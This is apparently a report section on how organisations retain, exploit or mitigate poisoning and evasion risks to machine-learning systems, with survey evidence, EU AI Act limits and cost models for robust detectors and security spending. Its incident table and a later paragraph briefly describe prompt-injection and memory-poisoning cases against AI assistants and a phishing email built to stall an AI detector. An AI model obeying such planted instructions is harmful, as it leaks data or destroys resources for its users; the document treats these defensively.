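An organisation can keep a risk deliberately or because nobody has looked at it. Surveys and interviews suggest that most organisations keep the risks of poisoning and evasion by default. They would struggle to make a well-founded decision, because nobody knows how often these attacks happen. Deliberately taking more risk can pay in principle, but the most detailed evidence for machine learning comes from modelled losses and mostly concerns accidents.

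### Retention by decision and by default

Suppose a bank has checked its training data as well as it reasonably can, and still expects a one-in-twenty chance each year of a poisoning attack that costs $400,000. To keep this risk deliberately, the bank would need five things:

- a written description of the residual risk, with the estimate and the reasons for it
- a named manager who owns the risk and reviews it when the detector or its data changes
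- a loss limit, such as $100,000 of unexplained fraud in a quarter, above which the bank must treat the risk again
- a reserve or a credit line that could cover the $400,000
- a recovery plan, with a trusted copy of old training data and fixed rules ready to replace the detector.

The reserve is more than a formality. Over ten years, the chance of at least one such attack is about 40%.

A bank that keeps the same risk by default has the same expected loss of $20,000 a year, but an attack will probably cost it more, because it may have no clean data to retrain on and nobody has the job of noticing a rise in fraud. Under NIST's AI framework, organisations should document the residual risks a system poses to its buyers and end users, which at least requires someone to look for those risks.

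### What organisations do in practice

The best-known evidence comes from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), by Kumar, Nyström and colleagues at Microsoft. They interviewed model developers and the people responsible for security at 28 organisations, 18 of which had more than 1,000 employees. All 28 said that the security of their AI systems was important, but only three said they were currently securing them. Another 22 said they were not, and three government bodies gave no satisfactory answer. Only six organisations were ready to assign staff to the problem.

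Most of the 22 probably did not weigh the risk and choose to keep it, since only five of the 28 organisations had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning. Many security analysts assumed that popular software libraries already resisted such attacks, and some organisations expected their cloud provider to deal with them. Where these assumptions were wrong, the organisations were keeping the risk without knowing it.

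The sample probably makes industry look better prepared than it was. It included no start-ups, and 22 of the organisations worked in fields such as finance, health care and cybersecurity, where people think about attackers more than in most industries.

A German interview study by Boenisch and colleagues, which *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) summarises, found a similar gap. Almost two thirds of the practitioners rated security as important or very important, yet 24% had not heard of any of the common attacks the researchers named, including poisoning and evasion.

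Some organisations also appear to choose more deliberately. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, surveyed 139 practitioners and asked why particular attacks did or didn't matter to them. Among those who dismissed poisoning, the most common reason, with 14 mentions, was that outsiders couldn't reach the training data. Eight doubted that anyone would want to attack them. Organisations had more protective measures if they had experienced an incident, expected one, or had used AI for longer. Their size made no significant difference.

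These answers show that some people had thought about the risk, which is the first step in deciding to keep it. Their reasoning wasn't always sound, however. Five people dismissed evasion with arguments about training data, which evasion doesn't alter.

The organisations in Mol's five interviews in Dutch finance, held in November and December 2022, came closer to formal retention. They required cyber risks to AI to fit within their risk appetite, the amount of risk they were willing to bear. But they mostly handled AI through their general IT procedures, and those asked had no separate inventory of AI components. One interviewee said that senior management would need pressure from regulators before it allocated a budget. Mol also heard that the lack of figures on threats made it difficult to weigh costs against benefits. Without such figures, a bank may also be unable to tell whether a particular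 risk exceeds its appetite.

More recent academic evidence is thin. In *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) surveyed only 12 professionals, some recruited at a conference in 2023. People with a security background tended to be more concerned about attacks on machine learning, while a machine-learning background made no significant difference. If this holds more widely, the people who build a model may not be the ones who notice that their organisation is keeping a risk.

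Larger industry surveys suggest that organisations still keep risk by default. Security Boulevard's *Survey Surfaces Rising Tide of Cyberattacks Involving AI* (2025) reports a September 2025 survey in which 54% of respondents said their organisation had deployed AI too quickly and was struggling to scale it back or use it more responsibly. Organisations also can't set loss limits for tools they don't know they have, and in another survey, reported by IT Brief UK, the share that couldn't tell whether employees were using unauthorised generative AI tools rose from 6.3% to 17.6% in a year.

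None of these studies examined whether a named person had accepted a documented residual risk, so they offer only indirect evidence that organisations mostly keep risk by default. Research on risk treatment hasn't supplied direct evidence either. McGee, for example, lists acceptance among four possible responses to a risk but treats only avoidance and mitigation as relevant to his study of AI in UK finance.

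### How often do attacks happen?

To keep a risk deliberately, an organisation has to estimate its losses, and the frequency of attacks is the hardest part to estimate. Grosse and colleagues asked 139 practitioners whether they had encountered a circumvention of an AI-based system, and 24 said yes. When asked what had happened, only five of the 24 described an attack on machine learning, three of them evasion and two poisoning. The others described data breaches or ordinary attacks such as the theft of computing power, or gave too little detail to classify.

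Even these five reports are doubtful. Two of the evasion reports concerned autonomous vehicles that misread images, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused this intentionally. One of the poisoning reports was more convincing. Employees of a partner company who labelled training data felt threatened by automation and either delayed the work or sabotaged it.

Security companies report much higher figures. BetaNews' *One in four organizations victims of AI data poisoning* describes a survey for the security platform IO, and Business Today's *AI governance gap* (2026) describes one for the compliance company Sprinto. The table includes both, along with a survey by the consultancy Kroll and one by IBM, which Aona summarises.

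| Survey | Who answered | What they reported | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues, 2022 | 139 practitioners | Described a case of poisoning | 2 people (1.4%) |
| Grosse and colleagues, 2022 | 139 practitioners | Described a case of evasion | 3 people (2.2%) |
| IO, 2025 | More than 3,000 security managers in the UK and US | Data poisoning in the past year | 26% |
| IBM, 2025 | 600 organisations that had already had a data breach | A breach of an AI model or application | 13% |
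| Sprinto, 2026 | Organisations | A major AI-related security incident in the past year | Nearly one in three |
| Kroll | Businesses | A security incident involving AI applications or models in the past two years | 76% |

Only IO's figure is directly about poisoning, and it is hard to believe. Only about a fifth of the people who reported a circumvention to Grosse and colleagues went on to describe an attack on machine learning, so a yes-or-no answer about poisoning is weak evidence that poisoning occurred. Poisoning may well have become more common since 2022, however. IO, Sprinto and Kroll also sell services to organisations worried about such incidents. IBM's figure covers only organisations that had been breached.

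Another approach is to count how many systems attackers could reach. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 practitioners between April and July 2023. Only 6.6% said that outsiders could access their training data. For evasion, 34.6% described systems that met the basic conditions for an attack without access to the model, but only 4.1% described systems that also gave outsiders access to the model itself.

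These figures don't measure the share of organisations at risk. Grosse and colleagues counted customers separately from outsiders, so the 6.6% would exclude a fraud ring that poisons a bank's records through its own customer accounts. Attackers can also poison data before an organisation collects it. About half of the practitioners (48.1%) fine-tuned models made by someone else, which could already contain a backdoor.

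The survey does suggest that some laboratory attacks are unrealistic. Grosse and colleagues compared 16 papers on poisoning with practice, and 13 of the papers let the attacker alter between 10% and 30% of the training data. Few of the practitioners drew that share of their data from public sources; most drew either a large share or none. An organisation that estimates its risk from such papers may overstate it, although later attacks on language models needed far less poisoned data.

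### Documented cases

MITRE's ATLAS catalogue separates incidents from exercises, in which researchers or security testers attack a system to see whether they can. This matters when deciding whether to keep a risk, because an exercise shows that an attack is possible but gives little evidence of how many criminals will try it. The first four cases in the table are in ATLAS.

| Case | What happened | Who was responsible |
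|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | Users taught Microsoft's chatbot to produce racist tweets. | Malicious users |
| Chinese tax system, from 2018 | Two people fed manipulated video to a facial-recognition check and issued fake invoices worth about $77 million. | Criminals |
| Cylance, 2019 | Harmless-looking text made an antivirus product accept malware. | Researchers |
| VirusTotal, 2020 | Someone uploaded many altered copies of one ransomware program to a site whose samples help train malware detectors. | Unknown |
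| Microsoft 365 Copilot, 2025 | An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant leak company data. | Researchers |
| Amazon Q, 2025 | Someone put instructions to delete files and cloud resources into a release of the coding assistant. Amazon reported no harm to customers' resources. | An intruder |
| AI assistants with memory, 2026 | Companies hid instructions in "summarise with AI" links so that assistants would remember them as trusted sources. | 31 companies identified by Microsoft |

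Attackers have also started to target AI-based defences. TechInformed describes a phishing email, found by the security company Proofpoint, that posed as a notice about a Gmail password. Its source contained hidden instructions meant to trap an AI-based detector in repeated reasoning, so that the email might get through before the detector reached a verdict. The attempt at evasion was real, but Proofpoint said only that it could have worked.

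Most of the malicious cases are cruder than laboratory attacks. The criminals in China didn't need to calculate a change too small to see, because nobody was watching the video. An organisation that asks only whether anyone would bother with a sophisticated attack may therefore miss more likely ones.

Even a long catalogue can't provide an attack rate, because no catalogue records how many times attackers tried. Ten evasion cases out of 20 attempts would mean something very different from ten out of 20 million. Catalogues also miss attacks that companies don't disclose.

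### Why few attacks come to light

Many successful attacks look like ordinary mistakes. If a detector approves a fraudulent payment, the bank may record a missed fraud without asking whether someone designed the payment to get past the model. One participant in the 2022 survey by Grosse and colleagues described a model that got worse because a badly configured filter had made a single family of malware too common in its training data, which resembled poisoning. A team could just as easily blame a filter for what an attacker did.

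Backdoors are even harder to notice until someone uses the trigger. Kumar and colleagues found that security engineers mostly had no way to detect or respond to attacks on machine-learning systems.

An organisation that has recorded no attacks may have failed to recognise them. Suppose attackers fool a bank's detector six times in three years, and the bank has a 10% chance of recognising each attack. The chance that it recognises none of them, and so reports that it has never been attacked, is 0.9⁶, or 53%. Mol's interviewees said they had not yet seen attacks on AI in practice, which could mean either that there were few attacks or that detection was poor.

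An organisation can still sensibly keep the risk if it estimates the chance of an attack as a range. If the bank thinks the yearly chance of a $400,000 poisoning attack is between one in 200 and one in five, its expected loss is between $2,000 and $80,000 a year. It doesn't need a more precise estimate if it could bear the higher figure and survive the attack itself, but it has no good basis for keeping the risk if it could bear only the lower figure.

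### Where the law limits retention

Some organisations are not legally allowed to simply keep these risks, even if they can afford the losses. Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop a system or sell it under their own name, to make high-risk systems suitably accurate, robust and secure. Where appropriate, they must take measures against data poisoning, model poisoning and adversarial examples, including ways to detect and respond to attacks. Breaking these rules can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower caps for small companies.

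The Act lets providers keep some risk. Under Article 9, a provider must take measures and then judge the remaining risk to be acceptable. A provider that has never examined the risk of poisoning could hardly make that judgement, so the Act mainly rules out keeping a risk by default, without examining it.

The original Act applied these duties to listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, from 2 August 2026, and to AI in certain regulated products from 2 August 2027. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. Providers should confirm the date for their type of system in the amended text.

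Article 15 also applies only to high-risk systems. A model that scores people's creditworthiness is high-risk, but the Act exempts systems for detecting financial fraud from that category. Cars have their own approval rules, so the article doesn't apply directly to a vision system that reads road signs. Other laws may still apply. Since January 2025, for instance, the Digital Operational Resilience Act has required EU banks to manage all their IT risks, including risks to the fraud detectors that Article 15 leaves out.

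### Taking a risk for gain

Exploitation goes further than retention, because the organisation chooses to take on more risk. Suppose a bank lets its detector approve more payments without review. Faster service brings in an extra $500,000 a year, while fraud losses rise by $300,000 and monitoring costs $50,000, so the bank gains a net $150,000.

Attackers can change this result because, unlike ordinary errors, they look for the weakest point in a new policy. If fraud rings discover that the bank now reviews fewer payments, and the extra fraud doubles to $600,000, the bank loses $150,000 a year instead. A bank that tries this should start with small payments and decide beforehand how much extra fraud would make it stop.

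Research on treating risks to machine learning contains almost nothing about exploitation. McGee notes that risks also contain rewards and opportunities, but the four responses he lists do not include taking a risk to obtain them. Three practices come close enough to be worth testing against the definition of exploitation.

### Letting AI agents work without review

An organisation that uses an AI agent can have a person check everything it does, which is safer but removes much of the saving. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, the 2026 study of insurance for agents, asks when it makes sense to let the agent proceed despite occasional failures. In slightly simplified notation, automation pays when

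W ≥ E[Y] + λ × CVaR[Y] + K + administrative costs.

W is the value of the automated task to the buyer, Y is the insured loss, and K is the cost of any control, such as human review. CVaR is again the average loss in the worst cases (here 5%), and λ is the charge per dollar of CVaR.

The researchers estimated these losses from traces, which are logs of an agent's actions. Fixed rules score each action on how hard it is to reverse, how much it affects, and three other features. Reading a file gets a zero for irreversibility, so it can't cause an insured loss. The rules then combine the scores with the customer's assets and insurance terms to estimate the loss in dollars.

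In one example, an agent repairs some code and then changes a live database without a trial run. The estimated chance of failure is 22.1%, with $29,200 at stake, so the expected loss is $6,453. With λ at 0.3, the premium for this job is $12,324. If a programmer would do the job for $2,000, unreviewed automation doesn't pay. The study estimates that a short review by an engineer would cost $80, which would be worthwhile if it removed even 2% of the expected loss.

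The researchers applied the method to simulated tasks for four types of customer and to 1,000 real traces from coding agents. The table shows the share of tasks for which automation paid.

| Charge for the worst losses (λ) | Simulated tasks, no control | Simulated tasks, best control policy | Real coding traces, no control | Real coding traces, best control policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 91.6% | 100% | 98.4% |
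| 0.3 | 78.7% | 79.1% | 95.9% | 96.6% |
| 1.0 | 51.5% | 67.5% | 83.6% | 83.9% |

If severe losses carry no extra charge, controls make automation less attractive because they cost money. Controls become valuable as the charge rises, especially for the simulated tasks, which include financial work with very large possible losses.

Choosing which tasks to review also matters. On the real traces, a policy that reviewed 18.8% of tasks reduced the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%, to about $3,100. A simpler policy of intervening whenever the agent used a tool from a list of dangerous ones affected 25.7% of tasks and reduced that average to about $5,000.

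A company that reviews the risky fifth of its agents' tasks is practising mitigation, and leaving the other four fifths unreviewed because the savings exceed the expected losses is exploitation. If it leaves its agents unreviewed only because nobody has thought about reviewing them, it is keeping the risk by default, even if it happens to make money.

The dollar figures are much less certain than they look. They come from the researchers' rules and from public cases in related fields, because insurers have not published claims for AI agents. An expert who checked 300 of the labels accepted 295 unchanged, which shows that the rules gave plausible classifications but does not confirm the size of the losses. The researchers recommend using the results to compare policies, not to set prices.

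The study is also mainly about accidents. Its proposed insurance contract excludes losses from prompt injection unless the customer followed specified checks on inputs and the contract explicitly accepts the remaining risk. An attacker who plants instructions for an agent will try to trigger the most profitable action available, so a failure rate measured on ordinary work could be far too low for attacks. The figures support letting an agent work alone on trusted material, but they don't show that the same policy would pay for an agent that reads email from strangers.

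### Selling robustness

A supplier might charge more for a model with a proof of robustness. One of Mol's interviewees wanted a certification scheme with concrete requirements for what counts as a robust system, which suggests some demand. But no study cited here measures whether customers would pay extra, or how much accuracy they would give up. Lost accuracy is a serious concern for image classifiers, because those with the strongest guarantees make many more mistakes on ordinary inputs.

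Even if the product sold well, this would still be mitigation, because the supplier would be charging for lowering the risk, much as a carmaker might charge for better brakes.

Keeping the risk becomes exploiting it if a supplier uses its confidence in the model to take on risk that others want to get rid of. Suppose a supplier of fraud detectors promises 50 banks that it will pay for losses from poisoning, and charges each an extra $30,000 a year. If there is a one-in-twenty chance each year that a poisoned update costs every bank $400,000, the supplier takes in $1.5 million a year and pays out an average of $1 million. In most years it pays out nothing, but in about one year out of 20 it owes $20 million, so the promise is a sensible way to exploit the risk only if the supplier can survive such a year.

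### Poisoning one's own data

Data owners can use poisoning techniques to check whether someone has stolen their data. In 2020, Sablayrolles and colleagues at Facebook's AI laboratory made small changes to images that pushed a model's internal representation of each class in a secret direction. They could then test whether another model's representations were shifted in that direction more than chance would explain. Even when only 1% of the training images were marked, the test gave strong evidence that they had been used, with a probability of less than one in 10,000 of such a result arising by chance.

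A related way to protect the model itself, one of the good practices Mol collects, is to train it to give unusual outputs for certain secret inputs, so that its owner can recognise a stolen copy. Suppose a bank invents ten payments and trains its detector to label each one "fraud" or "honest" according to a coin toss. An unrelated detector would match all ten labels by chance only about once in 1,000 times. If a competitor's detector matches them all, the bank has good reason to suspect a copy.

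Raff and colleagues point out that earlier work had recognised well-intentioned poisoning as a way to protect material that owners publish, but not data they mean to keep private. In the private case, the poisoning has no effect unless the data leaks.

All of these are forms of mitigation, because the owner is using an attacker's technique to make theft easier to detect and prove, not accepting more risk of poisoning in return for a profit. But marks can create a new risk. The secret inputs work like a backdoor that the owner has planted, so a fraudster who learned that the detector labels a certain kind of payment "honest" could try to imitate it. The bank can reduce this danger by choosing payments that could never occur, such as ones with impossible dates, and by making sure its payment system rejects them before they reach the detector.

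## How can an organisation choose among the options?

An organisation can compare its options by estimating what each would cost in a typical year, counting ordinary mistakes as well as successful attacks, and then checking whether it could survive a bad year. The arithmetic is simple, but organisations rarely know how often attackers try or succeed, and attackers can change both rates.

### When a robust model pays for itself

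Raff and colleagues compare an ordinary model with a robust one using five quantities:

- A, the clean accuracy of the ordinary model
- z, the accuracy that the robust model gives up on ordinary inputs
- p, the share of inputs that are attacks
- c_n, the cost of an ordinary error
- c_a, the cost of an error caused by an attack.

They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, and that the robust model gets attacked inputs wrong only as often as it gets ordinary inputs wrong. The average cost per input is then

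ordinary model: c_n(1 − p)(1 − A) + c_a·p

robust model: c_n(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + c_a·p(1 − A + z).

If both kinds of error cost the same amount c, these simplify to c(1 − A + pA) and c(1 − A + z). The robust model is therefore cheaper only if

z < pA.

For a model that is 95% accurate and for which 1% of inputs are attacks, pA is 0.01 × 0.95 = 0.0095. The robust model can therefore lose at most 0.95 percentage points of accuracy, and even the leading robust image classifier loses slightly more than that.

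If robustness also costs an extra D per input for training and computing, the condition becomes c(pA − z) > D. Raff and colleagues reach the same break-even point, but their preceding equation mistakenly subtracts the losses from attacks on the robust model instead of adding them.

Assuming equal costs is often unrealistic. Raff and colleagues give the example of a loan approved by mistake. An honest customer may return the money, or a court can order them to, but a fraudster may already have moved it to a country that won't cooperate. An attack can also have delayed costs, which Breier and colleagues say include lost customers, missed business and regulatory fines.

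### Allowing for partial protection

Real robust models stop only some attacks. If a share s of attacks still succeed, the robust model costs c_n(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + c_a·p·s + D per input. Subtracting this from the cost of the ordinary model shows that robustness pays when

c_a·p(1 − s) > c_n(1 − p)z + D.

The left side is the attack losses the robust model prevents, and the right side is the cost of its extra mistakes plus the extra cost of building and running it.

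In this hypothetical example, a bank's fraud detector checks one million payments a year. It is 95% accurate, and 1% of the payments are attacks. An ordinary mistake costs €10, mostly in staff time and annoyed customers, and a successful attack costs €200. A robust detector would be five percentage points less accurate and would still let through 30% of attacks.

| | Ordinary detector | Robust detector |
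|---|---|---|
| Mistakes on 990,000 ordinary payments | 49,500 | 99,000 |
| Cost of those mistakes | €495,000 | €990,000 |
| Successful attacks out of 10,000 | 10,000 | 3,000 |
| Cost of those attacks | €2,000,000 | €600,000 |
| Total before D | €2,495,000 | €1,590,000 |

The robust detector saves €905,000, so it is worthwhile if D is below about €0.90 per payment. It fails the simpler rule, z < pA, because five points is far more than 0.95. The results differ because of the cost of a successful attack. If that cost were only €10, the robust detector would prevent €70,000 of fraud, but its extra mistakes would cost €495,000.

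Adversarial training doesn't always reduce accuracy on ordinary data. In *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (2025), it slightly improved a model that identifies high-risk accounts. The model's score, which is the chance that it ranks a random high-risk account above a random low-risk one, rose from about 0.735 to 0.743 on ordinary data and from 0.658 to 0.666 under attack. A bank with similar results would have little reason to worry about losing accuracy, but it would also get little protection, because the score under attack rose no more than the score on ordinary data.

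The same study found that the cheapest decision threshold was higher under attack. A bank should therefore choose the best threshold for each detector before comparing the detectors, or it may reject a good one because its threshold was poorly set.

### Adding the other options

The same method works for avoidance, insurance and combinations, but each needs further assumptions. The following are also hypothetical.

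- **Robust detector:** the extra cost D is €0.10 for each payment it checks.
- **Fixed rules:** the bank avoids machine learning by using strict rules, which get 20% of ordinary payments wrong and let through 10% of attacks. They cost the same to run as the ordinary detector.
- **Insurance:** the policy pays all attack losses above a deductible of €500,000 a year. The premium is 1.25 times the expected payout, and attack losses are the same every year.
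- **Robust detector for online payments only:** a fifth of payments are online, and four fifths of attacks target them. The ordinary detector checks payments in shops.

| Option | Ordinary mistakes | Attack losses the bank bears | Premium and D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the ordinary detector | €495,000 | €2,000,000 | – | €2,495,000 |
| Fixed rules | €1,980,000 | €200,000 | – | €2,180,000 |
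| Robust detector | €990,000 | €600,000 | €100,000 | €1,690,000 |
| Ordinary detector with insurance | €495,000 | €500,000 | €1,875,000 | €2,870,000 |
| Robust detector with insurance | €990,000 | €500,000 | €225,000 | €1,715,000 |
| Robust detector for online payments only | €591,000 | €880,000 | €20,000 | €1,491,000 |

The cheapest option is for the bank to mitigate the risk for online payments, where most of the attacks are, and retain it for payments in shops, where the robust detector would mostly add mistakes.

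Insurance raises the average cost and makes little sense for losses as regular as these. The table also shows that one treatment can lower the cost of another, since the robust detector reduces the insurance premium from €1,875,000 to €125,000.

*The Benefits and Costs of Cybersecurity Risk Reduction* (Krutilla, Alexeev and colleagues, 2021) describes work by Mazzoccoli and Naldi that calculates the best mix of security spending and insurance. In some cases it was best to invest in both, spending much more on the premium than on security, and in others to buy insurance alone. These results depend on how much the insurer discounts the premium for better security, so a bank would need a real quote before relying on them.

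The same table can include exploitation, with its expected gain entered as a negative cost. If the bank expects to earn €300,000 by approving more payments automatically, it subtracts that amount from the option's total cost and adds the expected loss from the extra fraud.

### How the ranking changes

The next table repeats the calculation for different values of p and s. Costs are in millions of euros, with the cheapest option in bold. Insurance is left out because it never lowers the average cost under these assumptions.

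| Attacks (p) | Attacks that beat the robust detector (s) | Ordinary detector | Robust detector | Robust for online only | Fixed rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 30% | **0.70** | 1.16 | 0.71 | 2.02 |
| 1% | 30% | 2.50 | 1.69 | **1.49** | 2.18 |
| 1% | 80% | 2.50 | 2.69 | 2.29 | **2.18** |
| 3% | 10% | 6.49 | **1.67** | 2.27 | 2.54 |
| 3% | 30% | 6.49 | 2.87 | 3.23 | **2.54** |

Each option is cheapest in at least one row. With s at 30%, using the robust detector for every payment is cheaper than keeping the ordinary one only if more than about 0.43% of payments are attacks. With p at 1%, it is cheaper only if fewer than about 70% of attacks succeed. A bank that estimates s from a weak test could therefore buy a defence that costs more than it saves, so it has good reason to pay for an adaptive test first.

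### How much is security worth?

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, asked how much an organisation should spend when it can buy security in any amount. Let v be the chance that an attack succeeds without extra spending, and v(x) the chance after the organisation spends x. L is the loss from a successful attack multiplied by the chance that someone attempts one. The net benefit is

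[v − v(x)]·L − x.

The organisation should keep spending on security until the last euro prevents one euro of expected loss. Gordon and Loeb studied two broad families of functions v(x), which give the probability of a successful attack after spending x. They proved that for both families the best amount to spend is always less than 1/e, or about 37%, of vL, the expected loss without that spending.

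In one of their examples, a successful attack causes a loss L of $400,000, and spending x dollars on extra security lowers the chance of a successful attack from v to v(x) = v / (0.00001x + 1). If half of attacks succeed without extra spending, the expected loss is $200,000. The best amount to spend is then $41,421, about 21% of that loss, which lowers the chance of success to about 35%. If no more than a quarter of attacks succeed without extra spending, the organisation should spend nothing extra.

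The 37% limit holds whenever each extra euro reduces the remaining chance of success by a percentage no larger than the previous euro did. Baryshnikov and Lelarge proved this independently, and a short argument shows why. Let x* be the best amount to spend, and let h be the fractional rate per euro at which the last euro spent reduces that chance.

1. The last euro prevents one euro of loss, so h·v(x*)·L = 1.
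2. Every earlier euro worked at a rate of at least h, so v(x*) is at most v·e^(−hx*).
3. Combining these gives 1 ≤ h·v·L·e^(−hx*). Multiplying both sides by x* gives x* ≤ vL × (hx*)·e^(−hx*).
4. A number y multiplied by e^(−y) is never more than 1/e, so x* is at most vL/e.

The limit fails if later spending works better than earlier spending. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson constructed cases that meet Gordon and Loeb's original conditions but justify spending up to 50% of the expected loss. If he relaxed one condition on the smoothness of v(x), the figure could approach 100%. Hausken had already found counterexamples by changing more of the assumptions.

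Gordon and Loeb also assume that new security has no fixed costs, but a bank can't buy part of a robust detector. If 0.5% of payments are attacks, the expected attack loss in the bank example is €1 million. The robust detector would cost €597,500 in extra mistakes and expenses, or 60% of that loss, but it would prevent €700,000 of fraud. The bank should buy it even though doing so breaks the 37% rule. Spending less than 37% can also be wasteful if the defence doesn't work.

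The model covers a single period, but many defences last longer. Krutilla and colleagues extend it to include a security system's yearly loss in value and the return the money could earn elsewhere. In the $200,000 example, with 20% depreciation and a 5% return, their formula gives a best system worth about $183,000, which costs about $37,000 a year to maintain. The bank would get much more protection than in the one-period model, and yearly maintenance would cost slightly less than the one-period investment, but the bank would also have to pay for the system at the start.

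Some of the losses may also fall on other people, such as customers. Krutilla and colleagues report that when their loss is at least 1.72 times the organisation's own, the limit on what society should want the organisation to spend exceeds its entire expected loss. A bank that counts only its own losses will tend to spend too little from its customers' point of view.

*Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) recommends asking whether the next $1 million of spending would save more than $1 million. In one example, a company has a 20% chance of losing $100 million, and its first four investments of $1 million save $10 million, $3.3 million, $1.7 million and $1 million respectively. The company stops there because a fifth would save less than it costs. A bank could compare data checks, query limits and a robust detector in the same way, provided it recalculates the savings after each purchase. Recalculating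 is necessary because two controls that stop the same attacks save less together than the sum of what each would save alone.

### When the attack rate is unknown

To choose between the ordinary detector and the robust one, the bank only needs to know whether p is above or below 0.43%, the level at which its decision changes.

The random audits that Raff and colleagues recommend can help the bank choose. If reviewers check 700 randomly chosen payments and find no attacks, the bank can be about 95% confident that p is below 0.43%, and it can keep the ordinary detector. If they check 1,000 and find ten attacks, the 95% range for p is roughly 0.5% to 1.8%, all of it above the break-even point. At €20 a check, the audits would cost €14,000 and €20,000 respectively, while choosing the wrong detector could cost the bank hundreds of thousands of euros.

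If reviewers recognise only half of the attacks, the bank has to check about 1,400 payments and find no attacks to reach the same conclusion. The bank can estimate the share that reviewers recognise by hiding known attacks in the sample.

An average rate can mislead if attacks come in bursts, for example after criminals discover a new weakness. Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues (2025), in *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks*, model attacks that make further attacks more likely for a while. In one of their simulations, the underlying rate is 27 attacks per period, and each attack triggers an average of 0.6 more, which raises the long-run average to 67.5. They found that adjusting spending as attacks arrive worked significantly better than a fixed budget. The bank could therefore choose too little protection if it audits in a quiet month,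 so it should repeat the audit after any sign of a new fraud.

If an audit isn't possible, the bank can use a range for p. Suppose it believes that p is between 0.1% and 2%, with s at 30%. The robust detector then costs €459,500 a year more than the ordinary one at the low end of the range and saves €2.21 million at the high end. It is therefore the better choice of the two for a bank that wants to limit its worst mistake. Using it only for online payments limits that mistake further, because this costs €7,600 more than the best option at the low end and €82,000 more at the high end.

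The bank should vary its cost estimates too. *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (2026) multiplied each of the attacker's costs by a random number between 0.8 and 1.2, repeated this 50 times, and found that one of its main measures barely changed. But a bank that has never investigated a successful attack could be wrong about c_a by much more than 20%, even by a factor of five, and should test a range at least that wide.

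### Attackers respond to defences

The calculations so far treat p and s as fixed, but attackers may give up, try harder or look for another way in. Böhme, Laube and Riek (2019), in *A Fundamental Approach to Cyber Risk Analysis*, argue that probabilities are suitable for modelling opportunistic attackers, who try the same method on many victims. They recommend worst-case estimates or game theory for attackers who choose one victim and adapt to it.

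*Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (Ebel and Mitra, 2022) adds an attacker who keeps trying as long as another attempt is worth its cost. In one example, a successful attack costs the defender 10 units and earns the attacker 10, each attempt costs the attacker 1, and 75% of attempts succeed at first. As the defender spends more, the attacker makes more attempts to compensate, up to about 3.7 when the defender spends about 2.1 units. Attempts then decline, stopping when the defender spends 6.9 units.

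With these numbers, 6.9 units is also the cheapest choice for the defender. Gordon and Loeb's formula gives only 1.7, but at that level the attacker would probably succeed after several attempts, and the total expected cost would be 8.6. The best amount to spend can also jump between nothing, an intermediate amount and enough to deter every attack, so a small error in estimating the attacker's profits could lead to a very different decision.

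Deterrence could make the bank's robust detector more valuable than it appears in the table. Suppose a fraudster gains €150 from each success and spends €30 on each attempt. With s at 30%, an attempt earns €45 on average, which is more than it costs. If the bank reduces s to 15%, an attempt earns only €22.50, and a fraudster motivated by money should stop. An audit would then find few attacks, but if the bank switched off the robust detector because it seemed unnecessary, the attacks would probably return.

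Extra protection can also be wasted. In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026), once attacks are expensive enough, the defender's existing security deters them and further spending has no benefit. When attacks are very cheap, the defender does best by spending only on faster repair, which reduces its total cost from 6.57 to 4.10 units.

Attackers can also move to whatever the bank has left unprotected. Using the robust detector only for online payments was the cheapest option at first, but if all 10,000 attacks moved to shops, it would cost €2,615,000, more than doing nothing. The bank should therefore estimate how hard it would be for fraudsters to move, and keep auditing the payments it has chosen not to protect.

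Switching to a different model may not help if the same cheap change evades both. In the phishing study, the median cost of evasion was the same for a simple statistical model and a more complex one, because the cheapest changes to a phishing page worked on both. Blocking those changes made some pages impossible to disguise, so a bank may benefit more from removing an easily altered feature than from buying a more accurate detector.

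A successful defence can also attract better attacks. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) models an attacker and a defender who both invest in AI. The more the defender invests, the more the attacker gains from investing in AI that weakens the defence. A bank should therefore expect s to rise after it installs a robust detector, and should repeat its tests rather than rely on the first result for years.

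The bank can't predict any of these responses without knowing what attackers want. *Adversaries With Incentives* (2024) argues that most people who try to influence a model are pursuing their own interests rather than trying to sabotage it, so designers should account for those interests. It also warns that the more precisely designers model attackers' motives, the more they risk getting them wrong. For example, a competitor or a hostile state might keep attacking the bank even at a loss.

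### Rare, large losses

It may be sensible for an organisation to buy insurance that costs more than its expected payout, even though average costs alone would never justify it. Gordon and Loeb exclude catastrophic losses from their model for this reason, and Böhme and colleagues note that insurance markets exist only because organisations will pay to reduce uncertainty.

Suppose the bank has €25 million of capital and a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of losing €20 million in one attack, an average loss of €20,000 a year. Economists often represent caution by valuing capital on a logarithmic scale, so that losing half of it is equally bad whatever the starting amount. On that assumption, the bank should pay up to about €40,000 a year for full insurance. If it had only €21 million, the same attack would leave it with €1 million, and it should pay up to about €64,000 a year.

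A bank that doesn't want to choose a formula for how cautious to be can simply rule out any option that would leave it unable to pay its debts after a plausible attack, then choose the cheapest of the rest. In the earlier table, insurance looked like a waste of money because losses were the same every year. Under this rule, the bank might keep the robust detector for everyday fraud and insure only losses above €5 million.

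The bank also has to consider whether several losses could happen at once. If its detector and its identity checks depend on the same purchased model, one attack could defeat both.

### Poisoning needs a different calculation

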